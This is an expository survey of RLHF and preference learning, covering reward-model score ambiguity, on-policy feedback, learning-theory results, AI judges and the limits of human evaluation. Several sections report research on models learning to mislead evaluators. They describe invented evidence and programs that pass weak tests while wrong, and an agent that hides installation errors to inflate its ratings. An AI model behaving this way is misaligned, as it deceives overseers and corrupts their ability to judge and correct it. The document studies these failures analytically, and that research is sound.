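Even in a perfect reward model of this kind, the absolute level of the scores would be arbitrary. The formula for preferences depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number c(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt x doesn't change the predicted preferences. Scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of −97 and −99. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHF and IIA* that choices in this standard model determine the scores only up to a constant.

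If a user asks how to make a nerve agent and both answers contain a working recipe, a labeller may prefer the one with clearer instructions. That preference is recorded in the same way as one between two harmless recipes, so it doesn't show that both answers are unacceptable.

Ouyang and colleagues told the people labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness first when a request was potentially harmful. They acknowledge that the model usually follows instructions even if doing so could cause harm. When it was told to be as biased as possible, its outputs were more toxic than those of GPT-3 models of the same size.

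They did set a zero point for the scores, by shifting them so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. But they used the same shift for all prompts, so it does not establish how low a score makes an answer to any particular prompt unacceptable.

A few verdicts can fill this gap if the labellers rank every acceptable answer above every unacceptable one. Suppose they have ranked 1,000 answers to a prompt. A learner can find where the acceptable answers end by asking whether particular answers are acceptable, and it needs only 10 such questions, as with the cutoff score. The ranking greatly reduces the number of verdicts needed, but the learner still needs some to find the boundary.

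Including a refusal among the answers has a similar effect. If labellers always rank a refusal below an acceptable answer and above an unacceptable one, comparing an answer with a refusal shows whether they find that answer acceptable. They would rank the refusal above both nerve-agent recipes. This depends on labellers following the rule, and some might rank a polite refusal above a clumsy but harmless answer. Ouyang and colleagues left the task of training the model to refuse for later work.

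Ouyang and colleagues' labellers answered some yes-or-no questions about outputs, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice or contained violent content, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. At first the labellers also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A toxic paragraph is harmful in a chatbot's reply, but it can be useful as training data for a program that detects toxic text. Labellers therefore need a description of the situation to judge harm, and they often don't have one.

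Scores can also mislead even when every labeller reports their preferences honestly. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, each query offered one answer by GPT-3.5 and three by GPT-4. The reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher even when a large majority of people preferred GPT-4's. For example, if 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and choose among its three similar answers at random, each of those answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The standard model therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer a higher score. Comparing two answers at a time, which is the usual method, largely avoids this problem.

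### What training leaves in place

The objective in the third step has an exact solution, which shows what RLHF would do to bad outputs if training worked perfectly. For a given prompt, let

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The first term does not depend on π, so the best choice is π = π*.

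Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer with a probability of 0.10, the answer's score is 5 lower than that of every alternative, and β is 1. Its new probability is

0.10 · e⁻⁵ / (0.90 + 0.10 · e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00075.

So a bad answer that used to appear once in 10 replies now appears about once in 1,300. This is a big improvement, but the model can still produce the answer, because no finite penalty can reduce a positive probability to zero. Under the strict definition of alignment in the theorems, the model is misaligned both before and after training.

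To bring the probability down to one in a billion, the bad answer's score would have to be about 18.5 lower than the alternatives' scores. Comparisons cannot establish a gap that large, because labellers would prefer the bad answer only about once in 100 million comparisons, and InstructGPT's labellers made at most about a million. Developers could instead reduce β to 0.27, which would have the same effect on this answer but would also magnify every mistake in the reward model's other scores.

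The opposite problem arises with good answers, which can stay rare after training if the starting model seldom gives them. Suppose a refusal scores 5 points higher than any other reply to a dangerous request. If the starting model refuses 1% of the time, training raises this to about 60%, but if it refuses only once in a million replies, the rate rises to only about once in 7,000. Developers therefore have good reason to demonstrate refusals in the first step, before they rely on scores.

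The solution also shows that optimisation does not recover the absolute quality of answers, which the comparisons left out. Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt does not change the trained model, because it multiplies all the numerators and Z(x) by the same factor. If every answer the starting model can give to a prompt is unacceptable, training moves probability towards the least bad one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of this. Solving the formula for the score gives

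r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts the remaining term into the preference formula and trains the language model directly to fit the labellers' choices. DPO therefore has the same blind spot as the reward model.

### Feedback on the model's current outputs

Training changes which mistakes matter. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers is bad in a particular way. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most about 300,000 answers, so they would probably never have seen one like this. If the reward model overrates such answers by 10 points and β is 1, they will make up about 2% of the trained model's answers. Rechecking the original answers would probably miss the problem, but 150 answers from the trained model would have a 95% chance of including at least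 one such answer.

The main argument for on-policy feedback, meaning feedback on outputs of the model being trained, is that the new labels address the mistakes the model makes now, including those caused by earlier training. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the second and third steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the latest model each time. In practice, most of their comparisons used answers from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

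Sampling the model's answers to ordinary prompts misses mistakes that appear only with unusual prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suggest having labellers search for the model's worst behaviour and adding what they find to the training data. The labellers would then choose the queries, which the standard recipe leaves to chance.

Developers also use "on-policy" for training in which a reward model, rather than a person, scores the new outputs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why this works so well even though the reward model's scores add no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, training with a reward model and training directly on the comparisons lead to the same result. The most important assumption is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same preferences.

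The paper's experiments gave a different result. They compared two ways of training language models to summarise posts, both using the same human comparisons and the same DPO loss. Offline training used the comparisons directly. In online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the model trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries were better than summaries written by people.

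| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| Then offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Then offline DPO for twice as long | 52.2% |
| Then online DPO instead | 56.1% |
| Offline DPO followed by online DPO | 59.3% |

The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer comparisons to learn a simple rule for judging summaries, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a model that does well by that rule. In support of this, a small reward model was about as good as a large one at picking the best of several summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

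The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, online training raised the success rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. It also didn't help in another test, which scored summaries by how closely they matched the wording of a hidden human summary. A good judge in that test would have to know the hidden summary, and so could have written it. These results fit the explanation well, but they come from small models on one kind of task, and an AI did most of the judging.

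If the explanation is right, part of the success of reinforcement learning comes from making better use of existing labels. That part is not evidence that a learner needs to test more of its outputs against the ground truth. Unlike the reuse of existing labels, new human judgements can correct the reward model where it is wrong.

### How many verdicts a learner needs

Two recent theories replace comparisons with correct yes-or-no verdicts and study how much a model can learn from them.

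*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) examines a simplified language model in which each prompt has exactly one correct answer. The learner can find out only whether a complete answer is correct. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of correctness checks needed to make that answer likely grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, because the learner has to produce the correct answer before it can learn from it.

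When the starting model does no better than chance on a prompt, the number of attempts needed to find a correct answer becomes enormous. If an answer consists of 20 tokens with 10 options for each, a random guess is right once in 10²⁰ attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, a learner that receives only verdicts on complete answers cannot avoid this kind of exponential growth, which they call the "base model barrier".

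Verdicts on partial answers make correct answers much easier to find. If an answer has 20 tokens with 10 options each, a learner that can check after each token whether the answer is still correct needs at most 200 checks, because it can settle each token before trying the next. With verdicts only on complete answers, it could need 10²⁰. In a small experiment, the starting model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion for 4 of 32 groups of prompts. Training with verdicts on complete answers made no progress on these groups, but training with verdicts on partial answers did.

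This theory is about reaching a rare good answer, while safety is often about excluding a rare bad one. A bad answer with probability α also appears only about once in every 1/α attempts, and nobody can label it until it does. It does little damage while it stays rare. The danger comes from prompts that make it common, and the learner may get no labels for its answers to those prompts.

The second theory concerns which rules a learner can pick up from a finite number of labels. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, leave the language model unchanged and train a learner to choose among its answers. For each training prompt, the learner sees several sampled answers and is told which are acceptable. It must then pick an acceptable answer to nearly every new prompt, whichever rule on a known list is correct. The language model must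 have at least some fixed probability of giving an acceptable answer to each prompt, since otherwise the samples might not include one.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a learner can succeed with finitely many labels if and only if a number they call the "alignment dimension" is finite. This number is the largest d for which there are d independent pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. The pairs are independent if, for every way of choosing one answer from each pair, some rule on the list accepts all the chosen answers and rejects all the others. Labels for some of the pairs then give no information about the rest.

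In the forbidden-number example, where at most one output is unacceptable, the alignment dimension is 1 because the rule can forbid either number in a single pair but cannot forbid one number in each of two separate pairs. If the rule can forbid up to m numbers, the dimension is m. If it can forbid any finite number of outputs, the dimension is infinite, and no fixed number of labels is enough. The same is true if every prompt can have its own forbidden answer, unrelated to the others.

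When the dimension is finite, their learner works in two stages:

1. From the labels, it learns to tell which answer is acceptable when exactly one of a pair is.
2. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of sampled answers and picks the one with the most wins.

Suppose five of the sampled answers are unacceptable, and the learner always prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one. Each acceptable answer then has at least five wins, while an unacceptable answer can beat at most the other four. The answer with the most wins must therefore be acceptable, however the learner compares two acceptable or two unacceptable answers. If the starting model gives acceptable answers half the time, 11 samples are enough for an error rate of 1%, provided the learner has had enough training labels.

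The learner can give acceptable answers without finding the whole boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones. In one example, every prompt has two possible answers, the first of which is always acceptable. No finite number of labels can establish which prompts also have an acceptable second answer, but the learner needs no labels, because it can pick the first answer whenever the model offers it.

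These results do not show that human comparisons are enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu describe their question as one about preference data, but their learner receives correct information about whether each sampled answer is acceptable, even when all or none of them are. They leave learning from real comparisons as an open problem. Their guarantee also permits a small rate of unacceptable answers. It does support one part of the case for using labels without letting the learner choose which answers receive them, because their learner never makes that choice.

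### Whether negative labels do most of the work

Every comparison in RLHF contains both praise and criticism, since it raises the score of one answer relative to the other. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that the criticism matters more. On this view, people's preferences depend on endless details of the situation, but a finite list of clear prohibitions can cover what they reject. Each new prohibition would narrow the set of permitted answers until nearly all of those left were acceptable. If so, developers should ask labellers what is wrong with an answer rather than which answer is better.

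Cheng cites several experiments by others but presents no new ones. According to Cheng, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* penalised wrong solutions to mathematics problems without rewarding correct ones, and matched the results of standard reinforcement learning. *Negating Negatives* trained models only on answers that people had rejected. *Large Language Model Unlearning* made a model about as safe as RLHF does, with 2% of the computation. Cheng also cites *KTO*, but that method uses answers labelled desirable as well as undesirable, so it is not evidence that negative labels are enough.

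The mathematics result makes sense if the model has already learned a good deal. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 60% of the time and another 10% of the time. If a penalty nearly eliminates the first wrong answer and the other two keep their relative shares, the right answer rises to about 75%. But if the right answer had a probability of one in a trillion, penalising one wrong answer would mostly lead to other wrong answers. Cheng accepts that negative feedback works by shifting probability towards answers the model was already fairly likely to give. How well negative labels work therefore depends on how much the model has learned from text.

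In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theory, the basic algorithm updates the model only after a correct answer, and they prove that variants of it need close to the smallest possible number of labels. When only one of 10²⁰ answers is correct, learning that a particular answer is wrong rules out almost nothing. The rarer label is usually more informative. If 99% of a model's outputs are acceptable, a "no" carries about 6.6 bits of information and a "yes" only about 0.01. If 99% are wrong, these values are reversed. Negative labels are therefore more informative for a model that already behaves well, which is often the situation in safety training.

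The theorems on labelled streams partly support Cheng, because their detector uses only the negative labels. But negative labels never correct a learner that forbids too much. A model that refuses every request breaks none of the prohibitions Cheng lists. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and claims only that developers should teach safety, factual accuracy and consistency through prohibitions.

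The claim that prohibitions are finite and independent of context is doubtful even for safety. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking whether outputs were potentially harmful because the answer depended on context. Applying even a single rule, such as "do not contradict established facts", requires a separate judgement for each of an unlimited number of statements.

Cheng also assumes that adding a prohibition never permits something that earlier ones ruled out. This is an advantage only if every prohibition is correct. If labellers wrongly forbid blunt advice about avoiding an overdose, the mistake becomes permanent.

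## Whether the judge must be human, and how far any judge can be trusted

The theorems require only that the labels be correct, so a machine could supply them. Developers would welcome this because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and sometimes wrong. The main substitutes are AI models that judge other models' outputs and programs that check outputs mechanically.

### AI judges and written principles

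Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People wrote 16 principles, mostly about avoiding harm. A model already trained through RLHF to be helpful answered harmful requests, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers. Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons of harmlessness in training the reward model, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

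Later methods, such as those in *Safety Pretraining* and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, also use written instructions to grade or generate training text. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that gives reasons for its principles. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write training data and rank possible responses.

All of these methods depend on how well people can write down what they want. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no specification of harm can be complete. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a specification. Young claims that I(O; I) < H(O), so the specification always captures less information than O contains. In a proof sketch, Young argues that O lies outside the specification and must therefore contain information that the specification lacks.

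That doesn't follow. In the forbidden-number example, the sentence "only 7 is forbidden" describes K completely, although K is outside the sentence. Young's examples support the weaker and more plausible claim that the principle "minimise harm" alone doesn't settle every case a judge has to decide. Chemotherapy may be right for a patient it could cure and harmful for one who is dying, and people disagree about whether doctors do less harm by treating five moderate injuries or one severe one.

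### Labels computed from the same text

A simple argument shows that some AI judges can't tell a learner anything new. Suppose the judge learned only from the text that the learner has also read. Every label is then the result of a computation on that text, perhaps with some coin flips, and a learner with unlimited computing power could carry out the computation itself. If D is the text and Y is the judge's labels, then for every candidate L

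P(K = L | D, Y) = P(K = L | D).

The withholding argument therefore applies to the learner and the judge together. When 7 is missing from the text, the judge has the same examples as the learner and no better way to tell whether 7 is forbidden. Together they are one function from examples to guesses, and the adversary can defeat any such function.

In practice, AI judges often have information that the learner lacks. It may come from other text, from human labels, or from principles that someone wrote for the judge to follow. When GPT-4o judges a small model's summaries, its verdicts pass on some of the human feedback that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. Such verdicts can add information, but only because it came from outside the learner's text.

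The argument also assumes unlimited computing power, which no real learner has. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a learner that could work through all the possibilities would gain no information from the results of games. No computer can work through them all, but DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to beat the strongest chess programs of its time by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who had won.

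AI feedback can help in the same way when judging an output is easier than producing a good one. A model may detect that its finished answer breaks a rule it failed to follow while writing. Li and colleagues' models, for instance, became better at detecting toxic text and also more likely to write it. Feedback from an AI judge can bring a model's behaviour closer to its existing knowledge. If that knowledge is wrong, however, the feedback reinforces the mistake, and using several AI judges does not help if they all learned the mistake from the same text.

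### Programs as judges

A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. People have specified these rules exactly, so a learner with access to the checker does not need to guess which proofs are valid. But people may still not have written down what they meant to prove. If a mathematician accidentally gives a theorem contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a valid proof of a worthless result.

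Tests for computer programs leave more room for error because they cover only some inputs. APPS, a collection of programming problems, averages 34 tests per problem. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 would pass 34 randomly chosen tests about 97% of the time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model on a much weaker check. They rewarded its programs using only the two simplest tests for each APPS problem, to imitate their human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but were partly wrong. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

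### How AI and human judges compare

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise posts using an AI's preferences and another using people's. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. When raters compared the two feedback-trained models with each other, they favoured neither. In a separate test with conversations that invited harm, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

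AI judges can also do better than hurried people on questions with a known answer. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and showed them a model's answer and its argument for it. Before the model had gone through RLHF, the people were wrong about 41% of the time. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave GPT-4o whole passages from the same dataset, and it chose correctly on 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. The conditions differed, so these figures do not show that GPT-4o reads better than people with enough time. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

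A judge that agrees more with people isn't necessarily more accurate, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows. The verdict of the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. For the full set of tests, the correlation was only 0.49. A developer who chose between these automatic judges by their agreement with people would have picked the two simplest tests, which were the worse judge.

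People take part in all of these arrangements. They write the principles and tests, provide examples of good answers, and produce the answer keys and ratings used to evaluate an AI judge. They can also audit a sample of its labels. If people recheck a random 1,000 out of a million labels and disagree with 20, they would probably disagree with 12,000 to 31,000 of the million. Such an audit may entirely miss a rare and dangerous kind of mistake. And when a person disagrees with a label, the person may be the one who is wrong.

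### Whether human judgement is the truth or only evidence of it

A person who rejects a valid proof is mistaken, because validity does not depend on anyone's opinion. It is less clear whether people can be mistaken about values in the same way.

On one view, human judgement is the ground truth. A remark is insulting because people take it as an insult, much as a word means what its speakers use it to mean. If everyone accepted an output after full reflection, they could not be wrong to accept it. An AI judge might predict that considered judgement, but it would be wrong whenever it disagreed with it.

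Others think human judgements are only evidence of what is acceptable. Many societies approved of slavery, and most people today would say those societies were wrong, not that slavery was acceptable until opinion changed. If whole societies can be wrong, the labels people give now may be wrong too. A machine could then in principle judge better than people do, although people would find it hard to tell.

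The disagreement makes less difference to present methods than one might expect. Someone who thinks reflective human judgement defines what is acceptable can still treat a tired labeller's click as only evidence of it. Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish what people truly want, which usually takes experts without a time limit to establish, from the ratings individuals give under time pressure. The two views differ on whether judges with unlimited time and information could still be wrong. If their judgement defines what is acceptable, they could not be.

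Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat labels as evidence without settling that question. They assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical device and not necessarily a single objectively correct answer. To estimate the true preferences and each labeller's reliability together, they start by guessing the preferences, work out how often each labeller agrees with those guesses, use the agreement rates to improve the guesses, and repeat.

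Suppose three labellers who are each right 60% of the time prefer answer A, and two who are each right 90% of the time prefer answer B. If both answers were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds that A is better are (0.6/0.4)³ × (0.1/0.9)², or 1 to 24. A simple vote would choose A, but Huang and colleagues' method would choose B. It would also give this comparison less weight in training than one on which reliable labellers agreed.

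However, the method infers reliability only from agreement among the labellers. If most of them share a mistake, the few who avoid it will look unreliable. So although the method can reduce the effect of carelessness, it may amplify a prejudice that most labellers share.

### What a judge cannot see

A competent and sincere judge can still be wrong about an output because some of what happened was not visible. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* with an agent that installs software. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can try to install a second package, CUDA. The evaluator sees only a log of the agent's work. A failed installation normally puts an error message in the log, but the agent can use a command that discards such messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had not tried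 to install it.

Let not trying be worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6, values that fit the results Lang and colleagues report. Suppose the evaluator sees no mention of CUDA and thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried. The evaluator then rates the log at −3, the average of −6 and 0, whereas a visible failure gets −5. Hiding the error raises the rating by 2 points while making the real outcome 1 point worse, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. If half of all attempts fail, the evaluator overrates the agent's work by an average of 1.5 points. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation".

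A more suspicious evaluator prevents this but causes a different problem. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without any mention of CUDA means a hidden failure, that log gets −5.4, and hiding errors no longer benefits the agent. But suppose attempts succeed only 10% of the time, so the best choice is not to try. Not trying also leaves CUDA out of the log, so it gets −5.4 although it is really worth 0. The agent learns to attempt the installation and show the error, just to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", in which the agent gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but gets worse results.

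They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these problems must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator is not the best and the truly best behaviour does not look best. The difference between how good an agent looks and how good it is equals how much the evaluator overrates it minus how much the evaluator underrates it. Replacing the truly best behaviour with the behaviour that looks best increases this difference, so the evaluator must be overrating the agent more or underrating it less. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, and the result also covers DPO.

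Developers could correct for the problem if they knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour. The correction led to the best behaviour in three cases, but in the fourth the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of these two outcomes. They are consistent even with the absurd hypothesis that people strongly prefer successes in which the agent discarded error messages.

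Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the correction further. Their example comes from early research on human feedback, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching a video gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to have grasped it. If developers know that an evaluator believed this, they can attribute the positive feedback to grasping the ball instead of to what the robot actually did.

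The earlier theory described a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré describe it as a short list of features, such as "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand has grasped the ball", each with a strength. The evaluator's rating is the total of each feature's strength multiplied by its value to the evaluator. If both features have a strength of 1 after one video and the rating is 10, we know only that their values add up to 10. If a second video clearly shows the hand near the ball without grasping it, and the rating is 2, then nearness is worth 2 and grasping is worth 8. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the observations produce beliefs varied enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

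Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models, as long as a linear translation connects them to the features people have in mind. They leave testing this proposal to future work. It would also make human feedback depend on an AI's account of what the evaluator believed.

### Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead

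Wen and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models and real people. They used RLHF to train one model on the questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and another on the APPS problems. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged the answers to the questions, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

Training raised people's approval of the models' output but barely improved its correctness. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for answers from a model trained with a general reward model, and by 14.3 points for programs. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with one made for the task. The trained models invented evidence, quoted selectively and gave consistent arguments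 for false conclusions.

*Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), the newest attempt to check these results, failed to reproduce one of them under more realistic conditions. It found that the original code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. According to GPT-4o, about 87% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being true.

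Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a general reward model after giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the experiments with programming and the task-specific reward model.

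In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, members of Wen's team say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source. They add that many companies cannot afford to train on long passages. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of poorly informed judges. But a developer who could supply the passage surely would, and the original paper presented its results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF.

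The two sets of results fit Lang and colleagues' theory quite well. If the model cannot find the right answer and the judge training it cannot check the answer, the model can improve its ratings only by sounding right. When both have the evidence, it can also improve them by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on feedback from their users. Their work casts doubt on how strong the effect is when paid labellers have the information they need.

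### Inferring values from behaviour

Even when people see everything, their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want, so a learner must infer both their values and their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, a pair (p, R) explains it when p(R) = π. But for any R, there is a planner that produces π, namely one that ignores R and always behaves as the person does. Perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what they want.

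Scientists normally deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave like this.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of that, and always gets it wrong.

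Each takes little more to specify than the behaviour itself. A reasonable explanation takes more, because it has to include human goals and biases. Every reasonable pair (p, R) also has a reversed pair (−p, −R) that is almost as simple and predicts the same behaviour, but describes someone with the opposite values who is systematically bad at pursuing them.

To choose among these explanations, a learner needs assumptions about people's goals or errors that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and connect the need for them with David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

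Giving feedback is also behaviour, so the same problem applies to it. The reward model in RLHF assumes that labellers tend to choose the answer they value more, with random errors. Labellers who had the opposite values and tended to choose the answer they valued less would produce the same comparisons, since σ(r₁ − r₂) = σ((−r₂) − (−r₁)). Nobody believes this about real labellers, but the comparisons can't rule it out. Labels can therefore establish what is acceptable only if there are other grounds for believing that they are mostly right.

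Armstrong later suggested that language models could provide the missing assumptions, having learned them from human text. If Garry Kasparov makes a weak move against a computer with $700,000 at stake, he has made a mistake, but if he makes the same move against his young daughter, he may be letting her win. Armstrong described both situations to GPT-3 and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win, and it gave sensible answers.

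This is a good answer to the claim that machines have no access to human assumptions, but it is less clear that it removes the need for feedback. A reader who repeated the test got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but a version that had only been pretrained gave many kinds of unhelpful responses. Armstrong himself warned that a model might use a phrase such as "human flourishing" fluently without the meaning people give it, or might extend it badly to new situations. The text also contains the bad assumptions of the people who wrote it, along with the good ones.

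### Experiments on the people who give feedback

Some uncertainty about human choices comes from the way developers collect them. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that the people who rate a chatbot's answers often wrote the questions too. Medical experts, for instance, ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers.

Suppose experts are 10% of users but write 90% of the specialised questions. If 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer technical answers, 74% of the ratings on specialised questions will favour technical answers. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn to score technical answers higher on such questions, although most non-experts would want a plain answer. If developers instead assigned the questions to users at random, only 26% of the ratings would favour technical answers. The drop shows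 that the preference depends on who is asking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that developers intervene deliberately in how they collect preferences, for example by varying one feature of an answer at a time.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) use interventions to find out whether a user is biased. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with different, unknown probabilities. The user learns from the results and increasingly chooses the option that seems best. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

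The first kind of bias they study distorts results in a fixed way. Suppose a user fails to notice one success in five. An option that succeeds 75% of the time will seem to succeed 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose option actually succeeds 60% of the time would have the same experiences and make the same choices. If this holds for every option, an observer can't tell the two users apart, no matter how long they watch.

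The other kind is confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures that conflict with an existing belief. To detect it, the observer makes a favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased user keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 rounds were enough to distinguish the two very reliably. It took 27 rounds in a gentler version, where the observer never forced a choice and made the option fail only when the user picked it.

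Biechy and colleagues prove that observation cannot identify the fixed distortion and that intervention can identify confirmation bias. They do not prove, for any single bias, that intervention succeeds where observation fails. Whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias remains an open question. And if a user with the fixed distortion misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures do not reveal the bias either.

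The method is also far from practical. Biechy and colleagues tested it on simulated users, and they acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They also say that developers should never fabricate outcomes, so an acceptable test would need the user's consent and real evidence against the user's belief.

Such tests also do not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which holds even if the learner knows how the person would behave in every situation, including any that an experimenter might create. Biechy and colleagues' test works because they assume that the user wants successes and learns from them in a known way. Without that assumption, someone who keeps choosing the failing option might prefer it.
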